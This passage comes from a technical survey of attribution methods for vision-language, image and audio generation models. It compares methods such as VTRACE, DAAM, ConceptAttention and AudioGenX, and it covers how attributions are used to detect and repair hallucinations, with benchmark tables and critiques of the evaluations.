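| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE had the best areas under the insertion and deletion curves on all six benchmarks in both settings. In the joint setting, it led the next best method by 0.027 to 0.073 on insertion. VTRACE doesn't optimize its ranking of patches for removal, so its lead doesn't come partly from optimizing for what these metrics measure, as EAGLE's does.

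The distance from chance is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include a random ranking. Yuan and colleagues scale each curve from 0 to 1, then replace each value with the highest so far during insertion and the lowest so far during deletion. This raises insertion areas and lowers deletion areas even for a random order, so chance would give a gap somewhat above 0. ReAGent's gap of 0.055 on images may be close to chance.

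Switching off parts of VTRACE shows where its lead comes from:

| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the average | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without calibration | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

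The indirect paths matter most. Removing them lowers joint insertion from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing calibration lowers it only to 0.602. A simpler version could leave out calibration and lose little on this test, although the balance between image and text might then be wrong for individual pictures.

VTRACE's lead mostly carries over to other models. On InternVL3.5-8B, however, attention rollout had a slightly higher insertion area for the image patches in VisualPuzzles (0.622, compared with 0.617), and on the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, HETA was slightly ahead on joint insertion for MMStar. VTRACE also stayed ahead when the model's answer was wrong, but its ranking of patches was less faithful in those cases, with a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.31. The comparison doesn't include VSTREAM, so it can't show whether summing paths works better than learning a weight for each attention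 head.

VTRACE is also fast. Explaining one target took a median of 0.24 seconds, and explaining every generated token took only 0.26 because the table R already contains the totals for all of them. With sequences of about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 gigabytes of memory, while AttnLRP used 87. But VTRACE stores attention weights for every pair of tokens, so a sequence ten times as long requires a hundred times as many weights. Yuan and colleagues say they haven't yet tested it on long contexts, several images at once or longer tasks by AI agents.

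### What a sum of paths leaves out

Multiplying the weights of the links along a path assumes that each token passes on the same information it received. Suppose the position of "tree" draws strongly on the cat, with a weight of 0.8, and a later word draws on "tree" with a weight of 0.5, but only for information about the kind of tree. The cat then gets a credit of 0.4 for the later word, although no information about the cat went further than "tree". Pan and colleagues express a similar reservation about FlashTrace. Its scores estimate how much of a source's content reaches the target, but only removal tests can show whether that content had an effect.

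VTRACE's table also has no entry for the step where a prediction becomes a word. A model predicts "green" at the position of the preceding word, "are", and then adds "green" to the sequence as a new token. If the model took the fruit's colour from the picture while processing "are", that is why it wrote "green". The table instead records what the position of "green" drew from earlier tokens once the word was already there. The two may often agree, but a path through "green" doesn't show why the model chose that word.

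*DeltaTrace* instead runs a text model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original input and once with the chosen tokens masked, and divides the difference in log-probability among those tokens. Inside the model, it replaces gradients with the actual changes between the two runs. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace assigns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the value (the average weight times the change in value) and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the weight (the average value times the change in weight). Because the assigned shares add up to the full change at every step, the tokens' signed scores add up to the measured difference in log-probability.

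On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion area of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which ask for several facts at once. DeltaTrace measures only the total. Each token's share depends on rules such as the equal split, and masking one token alone might have a different effect. The published tests don't include vision-language models, so it is unknown how DeltaTrace compares with VTRACE.

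All these tests hold the written reasoning fixed, so they can't show whether the model would have written "yellow" and then answered "yes" if the fruit had been hidden. Scoring the whole response still captures part of the fruit's effect on the reasoning. If hiding the fruit lowers the probability of "green" from 0.9 to 0.3, the log-probability of the response falls by 1.1. If it also lowers the probability of "no" from 0.98 to 0.97, the log-probability falls by only another 0.01. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence that VTRACE finds the regions that influence the response as a whole, but weaker evidence that it finds those that influence the final answer.

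A better test of the final answer is to hide the top-ranked regions and let the model write its response again. Dong and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the reasoning tokens of a text model solving school mathematics problems. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and regenerated the response:

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |
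| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |

The random row is essential because blocking arbitrary tokens changed almost a third of the answers. Even with this control, the result needs careful interpretation, since many high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols, and blocking them may disrupt the text in ways that have little to do with the logic of the solution. For pictures, the equivalent control is to hide random regions of the same total size. The test requires a full generation for each altered picture instead of one forward pass, so it is practical for checking a sample of maps but not for computing them.

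Yuan and colleagues suggest that VTRACE can also miss image regions that the model used but that its written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. They blurred each patch of four pictures in turn, measured how far the probability of the response fell, and checked how much of the total effect each method's top 20% of patches covered. VTRACE was ahead on two pictures and level with FlowTracer on a third. On the fourth, a picture of a snooker table, VTRACE was behind AttnLRP and also highlighted the player and the edge of the table. When a response contains little about the picture, it is worth blurring a few low-ranked regions as well to check for missed evidence.

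## Explaining generated images and sound

Suppose a model now generates the picture from the sentence about the cat in the banana tree. The inputs to score are the dozen words of the prompt, and the target is a region of the picture or, for a model that generates sound, a stretch of the recording. A user might want to know whether "green" affected the colour of only the bananas or also the cat's eyes.

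Attribution methods for captions don't transfer easily to generated images and sound. Fixed-response scoring needs a probability for every output token, but diffusion models, a common type of image generator, don't generate images token by token. Gradients are also impractical, because a 512 by 512 image would need a backward pass for each of its 262,144 pixels.

### How a diffusion model uses a prompt

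A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, a 1.1-billion-parameter model from 2022, a text encoder first converts the prompt into one vector per token. The picture begins as a grid of random numbers set by a random seed. This grid, called the latent, is a compressed version of an image. At each step, a network called a U-Net estimates the noise in the latent and removes part of it. The U-Net contains cross-attention layers, which use attention weights to combine information from the prompt's tokens at each position in the picture. After about 30 steps, a decoder converts the latent into pixels. A different seed gives a different picture for the same prompt, so experiments on the effect of a word usually need a fixed seed.

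### Word maps from cross-attention

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, used these cross-attention weights to estimate which parts of a picture each word influenced. Their method, DAAM, has four steps:

1. While the model generates the picture, record the weight that every position gives to the chosen word, for each attention head, layer and denoising step.
2. Enlarge all of these maps to the size of the picture, because the deeper layers of the U-Net work on coarser grids.
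3. Add the maps together.
4. To get a sharp outline, keep only the pixels whose total is at least 0.4 times the highest total in the map.

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM's outlines on 200 generated pictures in which annotators had traced every object the prompt named. They measured overlap as the area shared by the two outlines divided by the area they cover together. DAAM's average overlap was 60.7% for ordinary prompts and 58.3% for prompts with shuffled nouns, which describe unlikely scenes. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects from text, scored 71%.

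Many words have no outline to trace, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well the highlighted area reflected the word for 2,800 word-picture pairs. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives got ratings around "good", while those for numbers and adverbs were closer to "fair". The averages leave out words that any of the three raters considered too abstract, such as "the".

DAAM maps can also help diagnose errors. When Tang and colleagues asked for two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", both appeared in 52% of the pictures, compared with 61% for two dissimilar things. The maps for the two words overlapped by an average of 47% for similar pairs and 23% for dissimilar ones. Prompts whose maps overlapped little succeeded more than 70% of the time, while those with a large overlap succeeded at most 36% of the time. However, the overlap may result from the failure rather than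 cause it. If the picture contains only a giraffe, the maps for both words may highlight it because there is no other animal.

Adding up all the steps hides when a word's map took shape. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, therefore saved DAAM maps at each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for 60 prompts with 16 seeds each. They measured how spread out a map was by its entropy,

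H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the map's total at position i. A map spread evenly over 1,000 positions has an entropy of 6.9, and one spread evenly over 100 has an entropy of 4.6. They also measured how much each map changed from one step to the next.

In the early steps, the maps were broad and changed a lot. By the middle steps they were steadier, and late changes were mostly small refinements. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map for "apple" covered the fruit, while the map for "table" spread across the surface under it. The tool divides the process into four named phases, but Xiao and Legrady chose that number for the interface and don't expect it to hold for other models. They also warn against reading the maps as proof of causation.

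### Concept maps in newer image models

Newer image generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. A U-Net leaves the prompt's vectors unchanged while the picture changes, whereas these transformers pass the prompt tokens and image patches through attention together and update both in each layer. Attribution maps can therefore cover only the words in the prompt, because adding "sky" to get a map for it would change the picture.

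Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this by adding words that draw on the picture without influencing it:

1. Choose some one-token concepts, such as "cat", "sky" and "grass", and convert each into a vector with the model's text encoder.
2. Pass these vectors through the model alongside the prompt, using the weights it already has for prompt tokens. The concepts can draw on the image patches and on one another, but the patches and the prompt can't draw on them.
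3. In each layer, take the attention output of every patch and every concept, meaning the content that attention has collected for it. Multiply each patch's output vector by each concept's (a dot product).
4. For each patch, convert the results into shares that add up to 1 over the concepts, then average over the layers.

If a patch has dot products of 2 with "cat", 1 with "sky" and 0 with "grass", the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the user leaves "cat" off the list, the share for "sky" rises to 0.73, although the picture is the same. A bright area therefore means a concept fits the patch better than the others on the list, and a poor list can make a wrong concept look convincing.

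Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs with known outlines. The table gives the average overlap in percent.

| Map | Image model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one type of object | Pascal VOC, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
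| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The difference between the last two rows comes from using attention outputs instead of attention weights. The ImageNet-Segmentation score falls to 62.0 when the concepts cannot attend to one another. ConceptAttention needs no training and adds little to the model's running time or memory use.

These numbers measure only how well the maps locate objects. DINO, a vision model whose attention maps don't depend on any word, scored 69.4% on ImageNet-Segmentation, nearly as high as ConceptAttention. So on pictures with one main object, a map can match the outline well without any information about a word's effect. The test also used existing photographs, and the researchers added noise to them before running them through Flux, so no prompt had produced the objects in them. And since the added concepts can't affect the picture, their maps can't show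 what a word caused. They show where Flux represents a concept, which helps locate objects but doesn't explain why the objects are there.

### Changing the word and keeping the seed

One can test whether a word affected part of a picture by removing or replacing the word, generating the picture again from the same seed, and comparing the two pictures. For a picture of a cat and green bananas, changing "green" to "yellow" should leave the cat unchanged if "green" affected only the bananas.

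Changing one word of the prompt may change the whole picture. In a pilot study, Tang and colleagues found that even minor changes to the input produced very different images, which is partly why they chose attention. If the cat moves to another branch when "green" becomes "yellow", comparing the pictures pixel by pixel shows little about the effect of the colour.

Tang and colleagues later ran a version of this test that kept the layout fixed by reusing the cross-attention weights from the original prompt, a technique from earlier work on image editing. They changed only an adjective. The original prompt was "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", and DAAM's map for "rusty" covered much more than the shovel. When they replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned grey or wooden too. This supports the broad map, but the experiment used three prompts and compared the images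 by eye.

It also shows that attention maps can miss differences between images because they leave out the content that attention collects. The sheds looked different in the pictures with the metallic and wooden shovels, but both pictures used the same attention weights, so their DAAM maps would be identical.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, avoid generating a second picture. They keep the finished picture, add noise to it and have the model estimate that noise twice, once with the full prompt and once without the chosen word. If the word helps to explain part of the picture, the two estimates should differ there. This is the closest equivalent of fixed-response scoring for a diffusion model. The score at position j is

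iⱼ = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂ⱼ(full prompt) − ε̂ⱼ(prompt without the word))²] dα,

where ε̂ⱼ is the estimated noise at that position, E is the average over random noise, and the integral runs over noise levels α.

Suppose the true noise at a position is 1.0, and the model estimates 0.9 with the word and 0.5 without it. The squared difference between the estimates is 0.16. If the estimates were swapped, the word would make the model less accurate, but the squared difference would still be 0.16. The score therefore measures how much a word affects the estimate at a position, but not whether the word improves it. Kong and colleagues also describe a signed version based on the change in squared error, which is +0.24 in the first case and −0.24 in the second, but they generally prefer the unsigned one because it varies less between samples.

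They then checked the scores by changing a word in a photograph's caption and generating a modified picture. The edit had a clear effect in one example and almost none in another. Their scores reflected this difference, but the attention maps didn't. In their view, the method could suit models behind an interface, but it needs the noise estimates, so it won't work with an interface that returns only finished pictures.

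Scoring one word at a time can miss overlaps between words. *DiffusionPID* (2024) extends the information approach to pairs of words. It separates what each word contributes alone, what both contribute redundantly, and what only their combination contributes, then uses the results to remove redundant words from prompts.

### What a word's tokens contain

Any map for a word assumes that the word's tokens carry its meaning. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by encoding the full prompt, replacing the vectors of all but a few tokens with those of empty padding, and generating a picture from the result. They then asked a vision-language model whether a given object was present, rather than comparing pixels, so changes in layout didn't matter. The model's answers agreed with human judgement in 93% of cases for single words and phrases, and in 81% for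 influence between them.

In FLUX-schnell, a fast version of Flux, most words and phrases depended on only one or two tokens. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican on its own. A map for "pe" would therefore explain very little about the pelican, even if it outlined the bird perfectly. Masking the tokens that couldn't produce their object on their own left 98.9% of the correct pictures correct, and reduced the share of pictures that didn't match their prompt from 16.5% to 13.0%.

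Tokens can also pick up meaning from other words. Kaplan and colleagues found such influence in 11% of 15,950 pairs. In the prompt "a pool by a table", the encoded token "pool" produced a pool table on its own. If the full prompt also produces a pool table, a map for "pool" could cover it and look correct, although the error came from "table". It therefore matters whether an experimenter removes a word before or after encoding. Deleting "table" from the prompt also changes the vector for "pool", while masking "table" after encoding leaves its influence on "pool" in place.

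### Swapping internal states between two prompts

Some image generators work more like language models. Janus-Pro generates a picture as 576 tokens, row by row on a 24 by 24 grid. In *LOCUS*, Huang (2026) ran Janus-Pro on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". Huang copied the hidden states of some image tokens from one run into the other and recorded how often the attribute changed to match the prompt of the run they came from.

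In the experiment, a simple classifier could read an object's colour from the image tokens with 67% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. But when Huang pushed the states of the earliest tokens towards a different colour, the object's colour changed in only 27% of trials, about as often as with a push in a random direction. The same push across all the tokens changed the colour nearly every time. A map of where the colour can be read could therefore highlight tokens that have little effect on the object's colour.

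Copying states also showed which tokens have control. To change the number of objects in half the cases, the copy had to cover the first 48 tokens. Changing their positions as often took 84, and changing colour, size or material took 163 to 232. When four rows of the grid were copied at a time, colour changed in 37% of pairs for rows 4–8 and never for rows 16–24. The important rows moved down when the object did, which helps rule out timing alone as the explanation, since the generator writes from top to bottom.

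The contrast between layout and appearance is based on a small sample of 10 to 12 usable pairs per attribute, and the confidence interval for the main comparison runs from 1 to 78 percentage points. In a separate check on 38 new objects, copying the tokens Huang had identified for colour changed the colour of 34% of the objects, while copying an equal number of later tokens changed none.

### Testing an editing instruction with gSMILE

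Removing words is easier to interpret when the model edits an existing picture, because the original fixes much of the layout. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, applies this approach to models that follow instructions such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The method, gSMILE, needs only the finished pictures:

1. Create dozens of versions of the instruction, each with some words missing.
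2. Edit the same photograph with every version.
3. Measure how far each result is from the original edit, using DINOv2, a vision model that represents the content of a picture as numbers.
4. Give each version the weight exp(−(δ/σ)²), where δ is its distance in meaning from the full instruction and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the change in the picture from the words present. The coefficients are the words' scores.

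Suppose leaving out "make" changes the picture by 0.1, leaving out "snowing" changes it by 0.8, and leaving out both changes it by 0.9. The regression then gives "snowing" eight times the influence of "make". Each score applies to the whole picture, so gSMILE doesn't show which parts of it a word affected.

Dehghani tested gSMILE on three image-editing models and compared its word scores with keywords chosen by hand. The chance that a keyword scored higher than a non-keyword, which is 0.5 for random scores, was 0.89 for InstructPix2Pix, 0.84 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.44 for Diffusers-Inpaint across ten instructions on one photograph. This comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The low result for Diffusers-Inpaint could mean that gSMILE explained the model badly or that the model followed its instructions badly.

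The regression's fit to the measured changes is better evidence. With 64 versions of the snow instruction, the regression explained 72% of the weighted variation for InstructPix2Pix, 62% for Img2Img-Turbo and 13% for Diffusers-Inpaint. The scores for Diffusers-Inpaint are therefore weak evidence of how it behaves. For InstructPix2Pix, the figure fell from 78% with 32 versions to 51% with 256, so the good fit with few versions may be partly due to chance. The instruction has seven words and therefore only 128 possible subsets, so 256 edits would be enough to test every subset twice with different seeds.

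With 60 versions, gSMILE took about 20 minutes for InstructPix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo, and under five minutes for Diffusers-Inpaint. LIME, an older method with a simpler distance measure, still took 17 minutes for InstructPix2Pix, so generating the pictures probably takes most of the time. Incomplete instructions such as "weather to" are also unlike what a user would write, and the model may react to the broken grammar as well as the missing word.

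### Learning a mask for sound with AudioGenX

The same question applies to sound generators, but over time instead of space. For the prompt "A vehicle is in motion, and the horn sounds", one would expect "horn" to matter most while the horn is audible. *AudioGenX* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the outputs of AudioGen, a model that generates audio as a sequence of tokens and uses the prompt through cross-attention.

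AudioGenX learns a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each token of the prompt. Multiplying the attention weights by M keeps the important words, and multiplying them by 1 − M suppresses them. For each audio token, the method minimizes

−cos(e, e_keep) + cos(e, e_suppress) + penalties on the size of M,

where e is the model's original internal vector for that audio token, the other two vectors are the results with the important words kept and suppressed, and cos is their cosine similarity. The first term is the factual objective, which asks whether the important words are sufficient. The second is the counterfactual objective, which asks whether they are necessary. A small network produces the mask, but it starts from scratch for every audio token, so AudioGenX doesn't get cheaper with use as a trained predictor does.

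Averaging the masks over a stretch of audio gives scores for that stretch. In the example with the vehicle, the score for "horn" fell from 0.80 between 1 and 1.5 seconds to 0.04 between 2.5 and 3 seconds, while the score for "vehicle" rose from 0.42 to 0.99.

The researchers tested the masks on five-second recordings generated from 1,000 captions. They regenerated each recording with the important words kept or suppressed, and used a separate sound classifier to measure how far the probability of the original recording's top label fell. A good mask causes a small fall when it keeps the important words and a large one when it suppresses them. The relevance maps in the table use the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

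| Mask | Fall, words kept | Fall, words suppressed | Average mask value | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.500 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 0.204 | 0.235 | 0.422 | 49 s | 8.6 GB |
| AtMan | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.497 | 7 s | 5.1 GB |
| Relevance map | 0.198 | 0.229 | 0.441 | 52 s | 41.7 GB |
| AudioGenX, factual objective only | 0.145 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 37 s | 12.0 GB |
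| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 0.405 | 0.455 | 63 s | 12.0 GB |

Unlike many tests on images, this one includes a control, in which a recording is generated again from the unchanged prompt. This alone lowers the probability by 0.128 because the output is random. AudioGenX's drop of 0.132 is therefore almost as good as possible, and about a third of its 0.405 drop would have occurred without suppressing any words.

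*AudioGenX* describes its masks as the smallest, but three of the alternatives in the full comparison have lower average values. Mask size doesn't explain its lead, since the version with only the factual objective has the smallest masks in the table and still does much better than the other methods. The form of the test may explain more, because it uses the scores directly as a mask. A method that ranks the words correctly but gives them all middling values will therefore do badly, while AudioGenX trains its masks for this kind of use and pushes their values towards 0 or 1. Removing words in order of rank would be a fairer comparison.

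The test also can't confirm the scores for short stretches, because the classifier labels the whole recording. Using one averaged mask throughout gave almost the same results as a separate mask for each audio token (0.137 and 0.402).

The masks seem to reveal a weakness in AudioGen. Across the test captions, "thunder" had an average score of 0.94, while "then" and "before" averaged 0.12 and 0.11, which suggests that the model makes little use of words about order. In one example, the prompt was for rain "without thunder", but the recording contained thunder, and "thunder" scored higher than "without".

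In a final experiment, the researchers picked 30 generated recordings that didn't match their captions and adjusted the masks by hand to strengthen or weaken particular words. The distance between the generated and real recordings on a standard measure fell from 16.9 to 2.7. But because the researchers had picked bad recordings, generating them again without any adjustment would probably have improved some of them too. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adjusting the masks.

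## Using attributions to find and repair hallucinations

When AudioGen added thunder to a recording of rain "without thunder", it produced a hallucination, meaning content that the input doesn't support. Vision-language models also hallucinate when they mention objects that aren't in the picture. For example, the caption for the cat in the banana tree might continue with "and a bird sits above it" when the photograph shows no bird.

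Attribution might help with such an error in three ways. A monitor could use it to flag "bird" as doubtful while the model is still generating text. Someone who already knows that there is no bird could use it to look for the part of the picture that caused the mistake, perhaps a leaf with a bird-like outline. Developers could also use it during training to make a model rely on better evidence. These uses need separate tests, because a signal that flags hallucinations may not show what caused them, and a method that finds the cause may only work once someone has established that the output is wrong.

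### Flagging answers by the spread of the map

Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues expected a model to be right more often when it relies on a small part of the picture. The revised version of their FastRM paper therefore uses the entropy of the predicted relevance map, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, as a measure of confidence. The paper's description of pᵢ is ambiguous. It could be patch i's share of the map, as in the entropy of DAAM maps, in which case a four-patch map with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.59, while an even map has 1.39. It could also be the estimated density of patch i's score among all the scores. This is worth checking before reproducing the measure, because a map with the same score everywhere has the highest entropy under the first reading and the lowest under the second.

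They set a threshold halfway between the average entropies of right and wrong answers, then tested it on 10,000 other VQA questions. LLaVA-1.5 7B answers about 74% of such questions correctly.

| Entropy of the map | Share of answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 63% | 84% | 16% |
| Above the threshold | 37% | 59% | 41% |

Flagging every answer above the threshold would catch about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 37% for flagging the same number at random. But most of the flagged answers would be correct.

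On POPE, 86% of the answers below the threshold were right. This is hardly an improvement, since *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 84% accuracy for the same model on all of POPE. Different prompts may account for some of the difference, but POPE also suits this measure poorly, because when the right answer is "no, there is no bird", the image contains no bird for the map to concentrate on.

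Entropy also doesn't depend on where the bright patches are. A map concentrated on the wrong object has the same entropy as one equally concentrated on the right object. A correct answer to "Is it sunny?" may draw on the whole scene and so produce a map with high entropy. Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues don't compare map entropy with the probability the model gave its own answer, which is available without extra computation.

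### Token probabilities and attention to earlier words

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, compared their detector with token probabilities. They asked three 7-billion-parameter models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra) to describe 5,000 photographs from the MSCOCO dataset and 5,823 from Pascal VOC. They counted an object in a description as hallucinated if the dataset didn't list it for that photograph.

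The table shows each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that a hallucinated object gets a higher score than a real one. Random scoring gives 50%. The memory figures are for LLaVA-1.5.

| Signal | Average AUROC | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the word | 62.2% | – |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 67.4% | 16 GB |
| GLSim, similarity between the object and the image | 65.6% | 19 GB |
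| Internal Confidence, logit lens on the image tokens | 71.9% | 30 GB |
| SVAR, low attention to the image | 80.3% | 18 GB |
| PAS, high attention to earlier output | 85.0% | 18 GB |

For comparison, FastRM's two-way split on VQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 65%, although it judges whole answers rather than objects in a description.

Probabilities are a weak signal of hallucination, partly because a language prior can give an invented object a high probability. After "a table set with plates and", "forks" is a good guess whether or not the picture shows any. A correct word can also have a low probability because there were many correct ways to continue.

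PAS, the Prelim Attention Score, adds up the attention that an object word gives to everything the model has already written:

PAS = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j),

where Aₕ(k, j) is the weight from object word k to earlier output token j in head h, and H is the number of heads in the layer. If "bird" gives 0.35 to the image, 0.15 to the prompt, 0.10 to the marker that opens the sequence and 0.40 to the earlier caption, its PAS is 0.40. The score needs no extra run of the model, and its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 stayed between 83.5% and 84.2% when the researchers changed how the model chose its next word.

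The idea behind PAS is that hallucinated objects come from the text rather than the picture. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tested this more directly. They kept the text fixed, replaced the photograph with others (80 for MSCOCO), and measured how much higher the object's logit was with the original photograph. A small difference predicted hallucination with an average AUROC of 82.2%. This is good evidence that hallucinated objects tend to depend less on the image, but the test takes 80 extra forward passes.

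It is less clear that PAS measures the same thing, because it also depends on how much the model has already written. If LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention evenly over 625 input tokens and all earlier output, an object mentioned after 10 tokens of output would have a PAS of 0.016, and one mentioned after 100 would have 0.14. PAS would therefore detect hallucinations fairly well if they were simply more common late in a description.

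Two details of the results fit this explanation. First, PAS uses the model's first layer, where the object word's representation doesn't yet contain any information from the image. Second, attention to the image, the prompt or the opening marker in that layer works almost as well on LLaVA-1.5, with AUROCs of 84.1%, 83.9% and 83.1%, compared with 84.2% for PAS. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point out that attention weights are bound to be correlated because they must add up to 1. Their baselines don't include a simple count of the preceding tokens, which would show how much of the result comes from position.

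### A detector that points the other way

Zhang and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that hallucinated words depend less on the preceding output than correct words do. Their saliency score multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value,

S = |A · ∇A|,

then averages over heads and normalizes within each layer. They computed the score from the immediately preceding output token for about 12,000 tokens, which human annotators had labelled as correct or hallucinated.

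| Model | Correct tokens, mean ± SD | Hallucinated tokens, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.47 ± 0.14 | 0.19 ± 0.09 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 0.36 ± 0.10 |
| InternVL 7B | 0.51 ± 0.12 | 0.22 ± 0.10 |

If the scores were normally distributed, these numbers would mean an AUROC of about 95%, far better than PAS. But between 18% and 28% of tokens with a saliency above 0.9 were still hallucinated, which casts doubt on that estimate. For LLaVA-1.5, 0.9 is eight standard deviations above the average for hallucinated tokens, so almost none of them should score that high. There may be very few tokens above 0.9, or the scores may be far from normally distributed. We can't fairly rank the two detectors without a measured AUROC on the same captions.

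The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. PAS adds up attention to all earlier output, while the saliency score covers one preceding token and includes the gradient, so a word can attend to a lot of text that has little effect on it. Position could also produce both results, because as a description gets longer, total attention to earlier output tends to rise while the normalized score of any single link tends to fall. Comparing correct and hallucinated words at the same position would test this. Zhang and colleagues show a description in which a hallucinated word has lower saliency than correct words before and after it, but one example isn't enough to rule out an effect of position.

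They also use the score to prevent hallucinations. Their system rejects a candidate word if its saliency is well below the recent average, and slightly strengthens attention to recent output. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 48.0% to 35.6%. Rejecting words this way requires a backward pass, which adds 30–40% to the time per token and takes too much memory for the largest models. Strengthening attention without rejecting words adds less than 2% to the time and lowered the share to 38.4%.

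Increasing attention to recent output by 15% helped, but doubling it raised the share of descriptions with hallucinations to 50.2% and cut accuracy on POPE to 57.8%, not far above guessing. Some dependence on earlier words keeps a description coherent, so neither increasing nor decreasing attention to them is a safe rule for all models and layers.

### Relying on the image and still being wrong

All of these detectors look for words with unusual support, but a word can have ordinary support even when the model has misread the picture. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard in the picture. An accurate attribution map would be compact and centred on the surfboard, so its entropy would be low, and attention to the image could be high.

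Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit to their own method. In one case, the correct answer was a traffic cone and Qwen2-VL named a different object, but the saliency score was still high. They suggest that the model was confident in its wrong answer.

Weak dependence on the image doesn't prove an error either, since a word such as "bananas" after "banana tree" can come mostly from the text and still be correct. These signals are therefore more useful for choosing which words to check than for deciding whether those words are true.

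### Finding the region behind a wrong answer

To study the causes of hallucinations, researchers mostly use POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether objects are in a picture. Some questions ask about absent objects that often occur with the ones shown. The original labels came from MSCOCO, whose annotators had missed some objects, so Neuhaus and Hein released a corrected version, RePOPE, in 2025. Repair tests need correct labels because, if annotators had overlooked a spoon, a method would get credit for changing a correct "yes" to a wrong "no".

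Chen and colleagues take questions that the model got wrong and run EAGLE's search with the correct answer as its target. If the model wrongly answered "yes", they search for the regions that support "no". They then remove the regions that keep the model from giving the correct answer and let it answer again. Their main measures are the average share of the picture they must remove to correct an answer, and the share of errors they can correct by removing at most 10% of the regions. On the second measure, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best alternative on each of the three models they tested.

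InternVL3.5 failed to recognize a spoon partly behind a fork, but found it once the head of the fork was gone. This suggests a specific weakness with overlapping objects, which someone could test on other pictures. In another example, the repair had a side effect. Qwen2.5-VL correctly reported a truck, but it also described the mask as a large black shape, apparently edited into the photo, that partly hid the truck.

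Gu and colleagues try to repair each answer with a single mask. TRACE searches for the ten of the 64 regions that make the correct answer most likely, and the model then answers with only those regions visible. For methods that rank all the regions, the evaluator tries successive steps of the ranking and counts the answer as repaired if any step works.

| Method | Masks in the final test | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, repaired | LLaVA-1.5 7B, repaired |
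|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | Steps of the ranking | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| iGOS++ | Steps of the ranking | 72.6% | 70.3% |
| Greedy search | Steps of the ranking | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| CoPAIR | One | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| TRACE | One | 94.4% | 96.0% |

TRACE repaired 255 of 270 errors on the Qwen model and 288 of 300 on LLaVA-1.5. The greedy search repaired slightly more but required much more computation.

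### What a repair proves

The search requires the right answer, so these repair rates don't measure how well a system could correct itself in use. On a yes-or-no question, knowing that "yes" is wrong is enough to change the answer to "no" without a mask.

These repairs are also weak evidence about the cause of an error. On the same RePOPE questions, the gaps between the insertion and deletion areas for iGOS++ and LLaVA-CAM are between −0.02 and 0.01, so on average their rankings are no better than chance. Both methods still repair about 70% of the errors when the evaluator can try many steps of the ranking, so random rankings may achieve a similar rate.

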